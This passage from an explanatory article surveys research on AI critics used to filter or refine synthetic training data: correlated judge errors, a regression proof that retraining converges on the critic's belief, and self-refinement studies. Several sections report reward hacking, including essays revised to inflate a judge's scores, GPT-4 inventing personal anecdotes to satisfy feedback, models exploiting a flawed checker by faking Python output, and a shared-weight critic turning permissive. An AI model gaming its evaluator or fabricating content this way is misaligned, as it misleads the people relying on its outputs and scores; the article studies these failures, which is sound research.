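In any case, a tempting option that misleads both generator and critic still puts a wrong answer in the dataset.

### Newer models and panels of judges

The models in the two large comparisons date from early 2025 or before. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Each judge picked the better response in 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A judge that errs on about 8% of all pairs would therefore err on roughly 60% of the pairs that another judge gets wrong.

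Faulty labels matter more for judges this accurate. If 2% of the labels were wrong and every judge answered those items correctly, those labels would account for a quarter of each judge's apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but that result may not hold for judges with so few errors.

Many pipelines use a panel of several judges instead of one. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula estimates how many independent votes they are worth:

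effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. A panel with only one judge per family was worth 1.9 votes. The full panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous items do not explain the result.

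Requiring a unanimous verdict still reduced errors. Individual judges were wrong on 28–36% of items, while 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. But the judges were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items. If the nine judges had made errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Majority voting often does no better than the best single model. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%; in two others, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent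 to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

Combining strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the panel's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three most accurate judges alone reached 93.3%, so the extra independence did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

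### What changing the model family achieves

The measurements differ on how much using a model from a different family helps. The first two rows of the table show regression estimates of how often models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The other rows show correlations between judges' errors.

| Source and test | Same family or developer | Different family or developer |
|---|---|---|
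| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 54% | 40% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 62% | 60% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE*, e-commerce labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The benefit of using a different model also depends on the task. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges built from five small open models. On one dataset, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.19 higher within model families than across them, but on another it was 0.08 lower.

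In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the first critic accepted 60 wrong drafts. Suppose a second critic has the same t and β, and its errors have correlation ρ with the first critic's on right and wrong drafts alike. Both critics then accept a share β² + ρβ(1 − β) of the wrong drafts. With Kohli's correlations, 33 wrong drafts remain if the second critic comes from the same family and 31 if it comes from another. With the correlations from *SynthAVE*, the figures are 37 and 28. A second critic whose errors were independent of the first's would leave 12.

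In this example, adding a second model accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing it from a different family removes two to nine more errors. A developer can measure the correlation for a particular pair of critics instead of relying on their brand names. In Kohli's experiment, about 200 labelled items were enough for a stable estimate.

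## A proof in linear regression: retraining converges on the critic's belief

The measurements so far describe a single pass through a critic. A retraining loop makes many passes, and each one changes the generator whose output the critic evaluates next. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved where such a loop converges in the much simpler setting of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data.

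### Retraining without a critic

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. According to the Transformer news article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, the models in the *Nature* paper that drew wide attention to the problem trained only on synthetic data, with the original human data discarded and the quality of its replacement unchecked.

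A generator that estimates a single number illustrates how this goes wrong. It produces data by adding zero-mean random noise to its current estimate, then averages the data to get a new estimate. Each new estimate therefore differs from the old one by a random amount. If the noise has standard deviation σ and each round uses n items, the expected squared error grows by σ²/n per round. Using larger samples in later rounds can keep the total error bounded, but it doesn't move the estimate towards the true value on average.

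### The critic and the cycle

In Yi and colleagues' model, the world produces an output y from a list of inputs x:

y = xᵀθ* + ξ

Here θ* is the list of true coefficients and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The critic has its own idea of the coefficients, θc, called its knowledge centre, and a tolerance r. It accepts an item when

|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input and σc is an allowance for ordinary noise. The critic answers only yes or no and never reveals θc. Its bias is the distance between θc and θ*, which Yi and colleagues assume is no larger than r.

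The loop has four steps:

1. Fit the coefficients to a set of real data, which gives the starting estimate θ̂₀.
2. Generate synthetic outputs from the current estimate plus fresh noise.
3. Keep the items that the critic accepts.
4. Refit using only those items, discard all earlier data, and return to step 2.

The proof uses synthetic inputs that point in perpendicular directions, which splits the problem into separate problems with one unknown number each.

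For one such number, with θ* = 1, θc = 1.2, r = 1, σc = 0.8 and σ = 1, the critic accepts outputs between −0.6 and 3.0. If the generator's estimate is 0.7, about 9.7% of its outputs fall below this range and 1.1% above it. The filter removes more low outputs than high ones, so the accepted outputs average 0.86. Retraining on them moves the generator's estimate towards the critic's value of 1.2, although the generator is never given that value.

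### One round: less variance, more bias

Filtering has two effects on the estimate's expected squared error. It reduces variance, the part of the error that comes from the luck of the original sample, because it removes outputs far from the critic's centre. It also adds bias if that centre is wrong. For a single unknown number, Yi and colleagues' result is approximately

squared error / σ² ≈ m₂/n₁ + m₂²/n₀ + m₁² + m₁m₃/n₀

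where n₀ is the number of real items and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The m terms describe the noise that the critic would let through if the generator already knew θ*: m₁ is its mean, m₂ its variance and m₃ its asymmetry, all in units of σ. An unbiased critic has m₁ = m₃ = 0, and any filter of this kind makes m₂ less than 1. The real data alone give an error of 1/n₀.

With 100 real items and 800 accepted synthetic ones, retraining with an unbiased critic at the tolerance above cuts the error from 0.0100 to 0.0057. If the critic's centre moves to 1.2, the error falls only to 0.0094, so a modest bias cancels most of the benefit. The same biased critic can harm a generator that starts out better. With 400 real items, the error is 0.0025 before retraining and 0.0059 after.

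More synthetic data shrinks only the first term. Even an unbiased critic and unlimited synthetic data cannot remove the error in one round, because the accepted outputs still depend on where the generator started.

### Many rounds: the estimate moves to θc

Theorem 4.1 gives the long-run result. After k rounds,

E‖θ̂ₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ̂₀ − θc‖² + pσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ

where E is the expected value, p is the number of coefficients, the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1, and nⱼ is the number of accepted items per direction in round j. The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1. The first term is what remains of the starting distance from θc, and it shrinks towards zero. The second is accumulated sampling noise, which also vanishes if the rounds use ever larger samples. The estimate then converges on θc.

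The true value θ* does not appear in the bound. It affects the loop only through the real data used to fit θ̂₀, and the influence of those data fades with every round.

The proof treats each round as a fixed rule plus noise:

θ̂ₖ₊₁ = T(θ̂ₖ) + noise

T maps the current estimate to the average that the accepted outputs would have in an unlimited sample. Without a filter, T returns the estimate unchanged. With one, a small shift in the current estimate shifts the next by the original shift times the variance of the accepted noise (in units where σ = 1). Cutting off both tails makes that variance less than 1, so T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, a value that it leaves unchanged. That point is θc, because the filter cuts equally from both tails when the estimate equals θc.

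The table illustrates the example over several rounds and is not a result from the paper. It omits sampling noise and holds the contraction factor at 0.7, close to the value that the example's tolerance implies.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from θc | True error | Outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 91.1% |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.245 | 0.045 | 92.0% |
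| 3 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 92.4% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 92.6% |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 92.7% |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 92.8% |
| Limit | 1.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 92.8% |

The true error falls to about 0.03 by round three, then rises towards 0.20. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the generator was steadily improving. The critic would accept 92.2% of outputs from a generator whose parameters were exactly θ*, a smaller share than from a generator with the critic's error.

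This loop still ends closer to the truth than it began. If it started at 0.9, the error would fall at first and then settle at twice its original size. If it started at 1.1, between θ* and θc, the error would rise from the first round.

A stricter critic makes the generator converge faster, but to the same point, θc. Each round removes about 71% of the remaining distance to θc if the critic accepts only outputs within one standard deviation of its centre, and less than 3% if it accepts anything within three. In this model, tightening a biased critic's tolerance therefore brings the generator to the wrong answer sooner.

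The filter needs limits on both sides. Yi and colleagues also prove that a critic that rejects only outputs that are too high drives the estimate down without end.

### When the critic starts with the generator's belief

Yi and colleagues motivate their model with a critic that has information the generator lacks, such as a human or a stronger model. They do not cover the case where θc equals the generator's starting estimate, but the outcome follows from their update rule. The estimate starts at the fixed point and the filter trims both tails equally, so the expected change is zero. If θc and the starting estimate are both 0.7, the error stays at 0.30 and the critic accepts 92.8% of the outputs, its highest possible rate.

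Such a filter is still useful because it pulls the estimate back whenever sampling noise moves it away. This prevents collapse but doesn't correct the original error. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that a model that filters its outputs by its own confidence can remain stable with no outside validation, though a stable model can still be wrong.

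Partial overlap is probably more common. Suppose there are two coefficients, both truly 1, and the generator starts at 0.7 on each. The critic has the first one right but shares the generator's value for the second. Because the perpendicular directions evolve separately, the first estimate converges on 1 and the second stays at 0.7. The combined error falls from 0.42 to 0.30, so the loop improves the model, but all the remaining error is the one the critic shares. Rajput and colleagues describe loops between language models similarly, as removing the errors a critic can detect and leaving the others as a lower limit on the error.

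The theorem also requires a critic that stays the same, and Yi and colleagues leave critics that change during training for future work. If θc moved to the generator's current estimate at the start of every round, the filter would have no fixed point to pull the estimate towards, and the estimate would wander as it does without a filter, though in smaller steps.

Real critics can drift in either direction. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts, using standards it inferred for itself. It accepted fewer answers each time and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the generator and critic share the same weights, so training can raise the reward by making the critic more permissive. Without safeguards, the critic came to accept almost everything, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions,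 fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

### Simulations, digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated regression data. Over 60 rounds with a biased critic, the estimates converged on θc rather than θ*, and they converged faster when the critic was stricter. With an unbiased critic, retraining on filtered data kept outperforming retraining on unfiltered data. The pattern was the same with random inputs and with differently shaped tolerance regions.

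The second test used images of handwritten digits. The generator, a small neural network, started with only 500 real images. The critic was another network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, and the loop kept the 10% of images of each digit that the critic scored as most real. Quality was measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares collections of generated and real images (lower is better). With a critic trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker critics, quality plateaued early or declined, and retraining without filtering badly damaged the images.

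But a second measure, based on the probability the generator assigns to real test images, improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. It ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images per round changed the speed of the early gains but hardly affected the final value. The digits kept looking sharper even as this measure worsened. This fits a critic that rewards realism but not variety, although a neural network has no single θc to measure the distance from.

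The source of the gains also fits the theory. In the main experiment, the strongest critic had seen 120 times as many real images as the generator. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement.

The third test applied the loop to SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, with a set-up adapted from the paper *Beyond Model Collapse*. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each round kept the 12.5% with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Over 15 rounds, the model trained on filtered summaries improved and then levelled off, while the one trained on unfiltered summaries fluctuated around its starting score.

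This filter had access to the reference summaries, so the experiment does not test a biased critic on language. The experiment also used ROUGE-1 both to choose the training data and to judge the result. If ROUGE-1 favours some kind of bad summary, the reported scores would not reveal it.

### Random and systematic errors in language models

A result from reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more probable, seems at first to contradict the regression proof. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common form of this training with a critic that makes random mistakes. They found that the outcome depends only on whether the critic accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If it does, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the critic's mistakes only slow the process. If it accepts a larger share of the wrong answers, they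 take over. Experiments with a small model on Python tasks, using artificially corrupted feedback, reproduced this threshold.

The difference is that Rad and colleagues assume the critic's mistakes are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is right, not on what it contains. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, t − β is 0.7 on average. But on a question about the misread rule, a critic that shares the misreading may accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. t − β is then negative for that question, and training would reinforce the error even though the average was still high.

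Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested non-random mistakes directly. They trained two language models on arithmetic using an exact checker, which raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%, and using deliberately flawed versions of it. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy, and the same was true when the checker systematically rejected right answers in a common format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and accuracy collapsed.

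The initial false-acceptance rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer false acceptances at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. This resembles the one-sided filter in the regression model, which pushes steadily in one direction. The flaws were artificial, so the experiment shows what a systematic error can do in training, not how often a generator and critic share one.

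### Improvement without outside information

In the regression model, a critic with the same belief as its generator adds nothing. A language model can still improve by judging its own work, because it may hold knowledge that it does not use in its first drafts.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the use of this hidden knowledge "sharpening". A sharpened model concentrates its probability on the answers that score highest by its own standard. In the simplest version, that standard is the probability the original model gives to the whole answer. The training procedure draws many answers to each question, keeps the most probable of them and trains on it. This works only if the draws include the model's most probable answer overall, so the number of draws required grows as that answer's probability falls.

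Sharpening has the same weakness as convergence on θc, because its target depends on the model and not on the truth. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time and many others less often. If that answer is right, sharpening can raise accuracy on the question from 40% towards 100%. If it is wrong and the model gives the right answer 15% of the time, sharpening pushes accuracy from 15% towards zero.

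Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models can gain by judging their own outputs. Their generation–verification gap, much like Lu and colleagues' verifier gain, is the rise in accuracy when the critic filters or reweights a model's outputs. On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for Qwen2 models of every size tested. On small Sudoku puzzles, it was 17 points for the largest Qwen2 model, which solved only 9% unaided, and about zero for the smaller ones.

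Song and colleagues then ran a retraining loop on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. Single attempts became more accurate, but large batches of attempts became less likely to contain a right answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have been converging on wrong answers to some questions. A zero gap would not reveal this. In the regression model, the gap is also zero once the estimate reaches θc, however far θc is from the truth.

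He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found a similar limit in reinforcement learning with rewards based on a model's own confidence or on a majority vote of its answers. Performance rose and then fell with every method they tried. The timing depended mainly on the original model, and the approach failed when the model's confidence did not match its correctness. In preliminary experiments, the model kept improving when the rewards came from tasks where checking is easier than solving.

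## Essay revision: when the critic's scores and human scores diverge

A generator can drift towards what its critic accepts even without retraining. In a refinement loop, the generator revises each draft using the critic's comments, so after several rounds the text may suit the critic better than it suits a reader. If the final draft is then added to a training set, the training data will include that drift. Essays have no answer key, so only human readers can provide an outside check on the loop.

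### Self-Refine and the early doubts

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its standard form. A single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback prompt asks the model to point to a specific passage and propose a concrete change. If the draft is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, for instance, useful feedback would be to replace the loop with the formula N(N + 1)/2. The cycle runs up to four times, and the prompt retains the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

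Across seven tasks, refining their first drafts raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gains came in tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. In dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. The evaluators in such tasks included both people and GPT-4, so part of the evidence came from one of the models being tested.

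On school mathematics, the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although only 74.8% were right. Even if it approved every right solution, it must also have approved at least 76% of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how heavily earlier successes in reasoning had depended on an answer key. In those experiments, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds, and GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Stopping at a match had kept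 right answers from being revised. Without the key, GPT-3.5 was more likely on GSM8K to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's writing results. The task was to write text that includes up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the requirement better than the drafting prompt did. With a clearer drafting prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1%.

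A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves through prompting alone in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Models usually revised well when given reliable feedback, so the weak step was producing that feedback.

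### Twenty-three essays, five rounds

Most of these doubts concern problems with a definite answer, but self-refinement had looked strongest in writing. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested self-refinement on writing against human readers' judgments. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving the quality the score should measure.

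The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model served as author and judge, in two separate instances with different instructions. The researchers did not tell either instance that the other was a language model. Both used the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style. In each round, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 on each item and overall, and wrote suggestions. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

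The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which makes four combinations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 essays in each combination, producing 92 sequences of revisions per model.

Twenty-three paid raters with humanities backgrounds provided an outside check, and three of them graded each essay with the same rubric. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could credit an essay just for being a revision. Pan and colleagues also used an "offline judge", a copy of the same model that saw one essay at a time without the history and had no influence on the revisions.

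GPT-3.5's judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than people did. The judge's scores levelled off near their peak, while the human scores fell in the last round. A developer who kept the final version because of the judge's score would often have kept a worse essay than one from an earlier round.

Conventions was the only rubric item on which GPT-3.5's judge and the human raters strongly agreed, and both scored it steadily higher. On the other items, the human scores either stopped rising after one revision or declined in the last few rounds. GPT-4's judge also gave inflated scores, but its scores and the human ratings of GPT-4's essays both rose in the later rounds.

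### What changed from draft to draft

One of GPT-3.5's published sequences shows what the judge was rewarding. The essay is about a student who starts a choral speaking team and learns to lead it after most members miss a practice.

| Version | Main change | Style | Depth | Details | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Revision 1 | Rewords sentences, adds no new events | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
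| Revision 2 | Adds two sentences explaining the lesson | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Revision 3 | Almost none | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Revision 4 | Cuts the closing joke, adds more on leadership | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 5 | Adds another sentence on leadership | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The judge's critique of the original cited a lack of vivid sensory description. Revision 1 described the same wind, rain and muddy water in slightly different words, yet the judge's next critique cited vivid sensory description as a strength, and the score for details rose by three points. A later critique called for specifics about how the student had won the team over. The author had no further information about the student's life, so it never supplied them and added general remarks about leadership instead.

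Revision 3 is nearly identical to revision 2, yet its score for details is two points lower. Some of the score changes in any single sequence are therefore noise, which is why the averages over many essays matter.

A GPT-4 sequence shows a different problem, fabrication. The original was a short, impersonal essay about happiness, and the judge's feedback was to add personal anecdotes. GPT-4 invented one about the writer's "college years", though the essay was for a college application, and later added a friend called Lisa who is a successful lawyer. The depth score rose from 7 to 9 after the first anecdote appeared. Like the judge, the human raters could not have known these stories were false, and the rubric did not cover truthfulness. So even close agreement between the judge and human readers would not have kept this essay out of a dataset.

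### Shared weights or shared context?

Pan and colleagues suggest that the scores diverge because the same model writes and judges the essays, relying on the same shortcuts in both roles. If the model treats elaborate wording as a sign of depth, it will use it when writing and reward it when judging.

But the offline judge had the same weights and the same rubric, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. A shortcut built into the weights should have misled it as well. The visible history also made a large difference to GPT-3.5's results:

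| Earlier rounds the author saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

This pattern depended on whether the judge and the author saw the same history, and nobody has yet explained why. The amount of history cannot explain it, because the settings with unequal histories included more text than the one in which both roles saw a single round. A judge's tendency to raise its score when it sees that the author has followed its advice cannot fully explain it either, because the judge saw at least one earlier round in all four settings.

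Shared context therefore explains much of the gap between the critic's scores and the human scores. Pan and colleagues never tried a different model as the judge, so it is unclear how much shared weights contributed. Each setting also had only 23 essays, so a gap may exist even where the difference was not statistically significant. The offline judge matched the human scores on average, but it may still have disagreed with people about individual essays.

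An easy precaution against inflated scores is to have a fresh copy of the critic, with no access to the history, score the final draft. It is less clear that a fresh context helps a critic find errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had a model review its own work either in the session that produced it or in a new one, and reported an advantage for the new session. A later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), puts the two at 28.6% and 27.1% on F1, which combines the share of real errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right. The difference is not statistically significant. In VeriMap, too, hiding a model's earlier answer did not stop it from repeating most of its errors.

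Asking for another review in the same session seems to do harm. In *Cross-Context Review*, 26.2% of reported errors were real with one review and 21.0% with two. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes another experiment, in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

### Keeping the version with the best score

Scores can also become inflated without a shared history. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran a loop in which the model saw only the latest draft or feedback at each step. They measured self-bias, which is the average amount by which a model overrates its own output:

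self-bias = average of (model's score − true score)

The researchers' main task was translation into English from four languages with relatively little training data, including Yoruba and Igbo. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error takes off 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. For most results, the researchers estimated the true score by automatically comparing the translation with a reference translation.

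Self-bias grew over ten rounds in all six models tested. To check the pattern for three of the models, a graduate student graded 50 Yoruba translations from before and after the ten rounds. Compared with the student's grades, GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the translations had not measurably improved.

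Part of the growth may come from the loop's acceptance rule, which kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Any judge makes random errors, and a rule like this favours drafts the judge happens to overrate. The same thing happens when a pipeline draws several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If 32 translations are equally good and the random error in the judge's scores has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

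Xu and colleagues found inflation of this kind when they had three open models choose among their own translations. LLaMA2-7B overrated its output by 8.8 points when it had one candidate and by 20.9 points when it chose the best of 32. The other two models showed smaller increases.

Rescoring the chosen draft would remove the inflation due to chance, but not the inflation due to a preference the model shows every time. Xu and colleagues found signs of such a preference when they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations from another system. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models tended to rate them as improvements. Refinement also made translations more fluent and easier to understand but no more accurate, much as GPT-3.5's essays kept improving in grammar and punctuation but not in depth.

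Selection cannot explain Pan and colleagues' result, because their loop always continued from the latest essay, whatever its score. The two experiments probably show different ways a critic's score can diverge from quality.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

One of GPT-4's translations suggests that a model may miss errors it can fix. The reference reads, in part, "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". GPT-4 first wrote about four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes, which gets the animals, their age and the course of the disease wrong. It kept all three errors through two revisions. A human grader gave the last version −11, and GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

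The researchers then replaced GPT-4's own feedback with feedback from a program with access to the reference translation. The program gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. After two revisions, GPT-4 had the age, the animals and the disease right, and the human grader took off only 1 point. GPT-4 was already able to produce the better translation, but its own feedback had not led it to do so.

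Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this distinction systematically by planting the same error in two places. In one condition the error is in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the other, the user's message contains the error and the model responds to it. A model that fixes the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but does not apply it to its own text. Tsui calls the shortfall the self-correction blind spot:

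self-correction blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own text / accuracy with the error in the user's)

This measure is narrower than a shared blind spot because it counts only failures that depend on where the error appears. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, so the models missed nearly two thirds of the errors in their own text that they could fix in a user's. When school mathematics solutions contained planted errors, for example, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time if the error was in the user's text and 18% if it was in their own reply.

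Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% and raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 18% to 80%. Tsui also produced part of the effect by altering the internal activity of two small models so that they processed their own text more like a user's.

These errors were planted, however. A model's natural errors are a harder test, because the model often made them for lack of knowledge. Tsui collected natural errors from three small models, each with seven or eight billion weights, and showed them to the models as if a user had written them. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on how often the models had the knowledge to correct an error but hadn't used it, because they may also have failed to use what they knew when the error appeared in the user's message.

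The lower figures are more relevant to anyone building a dataset, because a dataset contains natural errors. They suggest that moving a draft into a new message or session will let these models correct only a minority of their errors, which would help explain why fresh contexts made so little difference to error-finding. The translation example involved more than a new context, because the program also told GPT-4 where its errors were.

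### Newer evidence and trained self-correction

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but later work still finds that prompted refinement can make outputs worse. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* applied Self-Refine to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and found that it often lowered the share of correct programs. Critics reported flaws in working code, and the generator introduced bugs while trying to fix them. A smaller critic model made the results worse and cost more, because it triggered unnecessary rounds of revision. A critic that rejects correct answers is therefore more harmful in a refinement loop than in a filter, which would only discard them.

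Inflated scores also persist. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's prompt to get higher scores from a judge and ended up adding a stock introduction, full of terms the judge favoured, to every explanation. A small human check can also mislead. In the same project, the team tuned a judge on 15 code directories, where it then agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

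Training against the critic can widen the gap. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a small model trained using its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Models can learn to correct themselves, though. Kamoi and colleagues had already found that large-scale fine-tuning, typically on more than 100,000 examples of feedback, worked where prompting did not. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples, taken from a dataset of reasoning models' output because such output often includes mistakes being made and then fixed, which ordinary instruction datasets hardly ever do. The blind spot shrank by 76%. On planted errors in school mathematics, the model's accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own text, but fell from 65% to 56%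 when the error was the user's. A small part of the reduction in the blind spot therefore came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors.

In Tsui's tests, models with full reasoning training had little or no self-correction blind spot, and were sometimes better at correcting errors in their own text than in a user's. Tsui credits this partly to reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, which lets a model learn by trial and error which repairs work. That training relies on an answer key, so these models' later ability to correct themselves without help comes partly from an outside check.

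## Constitutional AI: critiques and preferences from the model itself

In the essay experiments, human raters revealed where the critic's scores went wrong. Human judgement is harder to collect when training a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers, which usually takes tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those labels with a language model that applied a short list of written principles, called a constitution. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They used no human labels for harmlessness in training, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

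Constitutional AI starts with an assistant trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complies with harmful requests. The largest models in the study had 52 billion parameters.

### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The first stage turns the assistant's harmful answers into training examples of harmless ones:

1. The researchers collect prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote another 140,335.
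2. The assistant answers each prompt. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
3. The pipeline draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of an instruction for criticising the answer, such as identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and a matching instruction for revising it.
4. The same model writes the critique, then the revision.
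5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions per prompt.
6. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model, one that has learned from text but not yet become an assistant, on the revisions from all four rounds. They add the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

A shared blind spot could affect several of these steps. A model wrote about three quarters of the prompts, so harms that it rarely writes about will be rare in the data. The model's critique may miss a harm in its own answer, and the revision may then keep it. Bai and colleagues describe no step that discards bad revisions, so harms the critique misses can end up in the training set.

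Drawing principles at random can also cause the model to miss harms. If the model notices a harm only when prompted with one particular principle, the chance that this principle comes up in four draws is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. Most of the 16 principles overlap, which makes such cases less common.

### Preference labels and reinforcement learning

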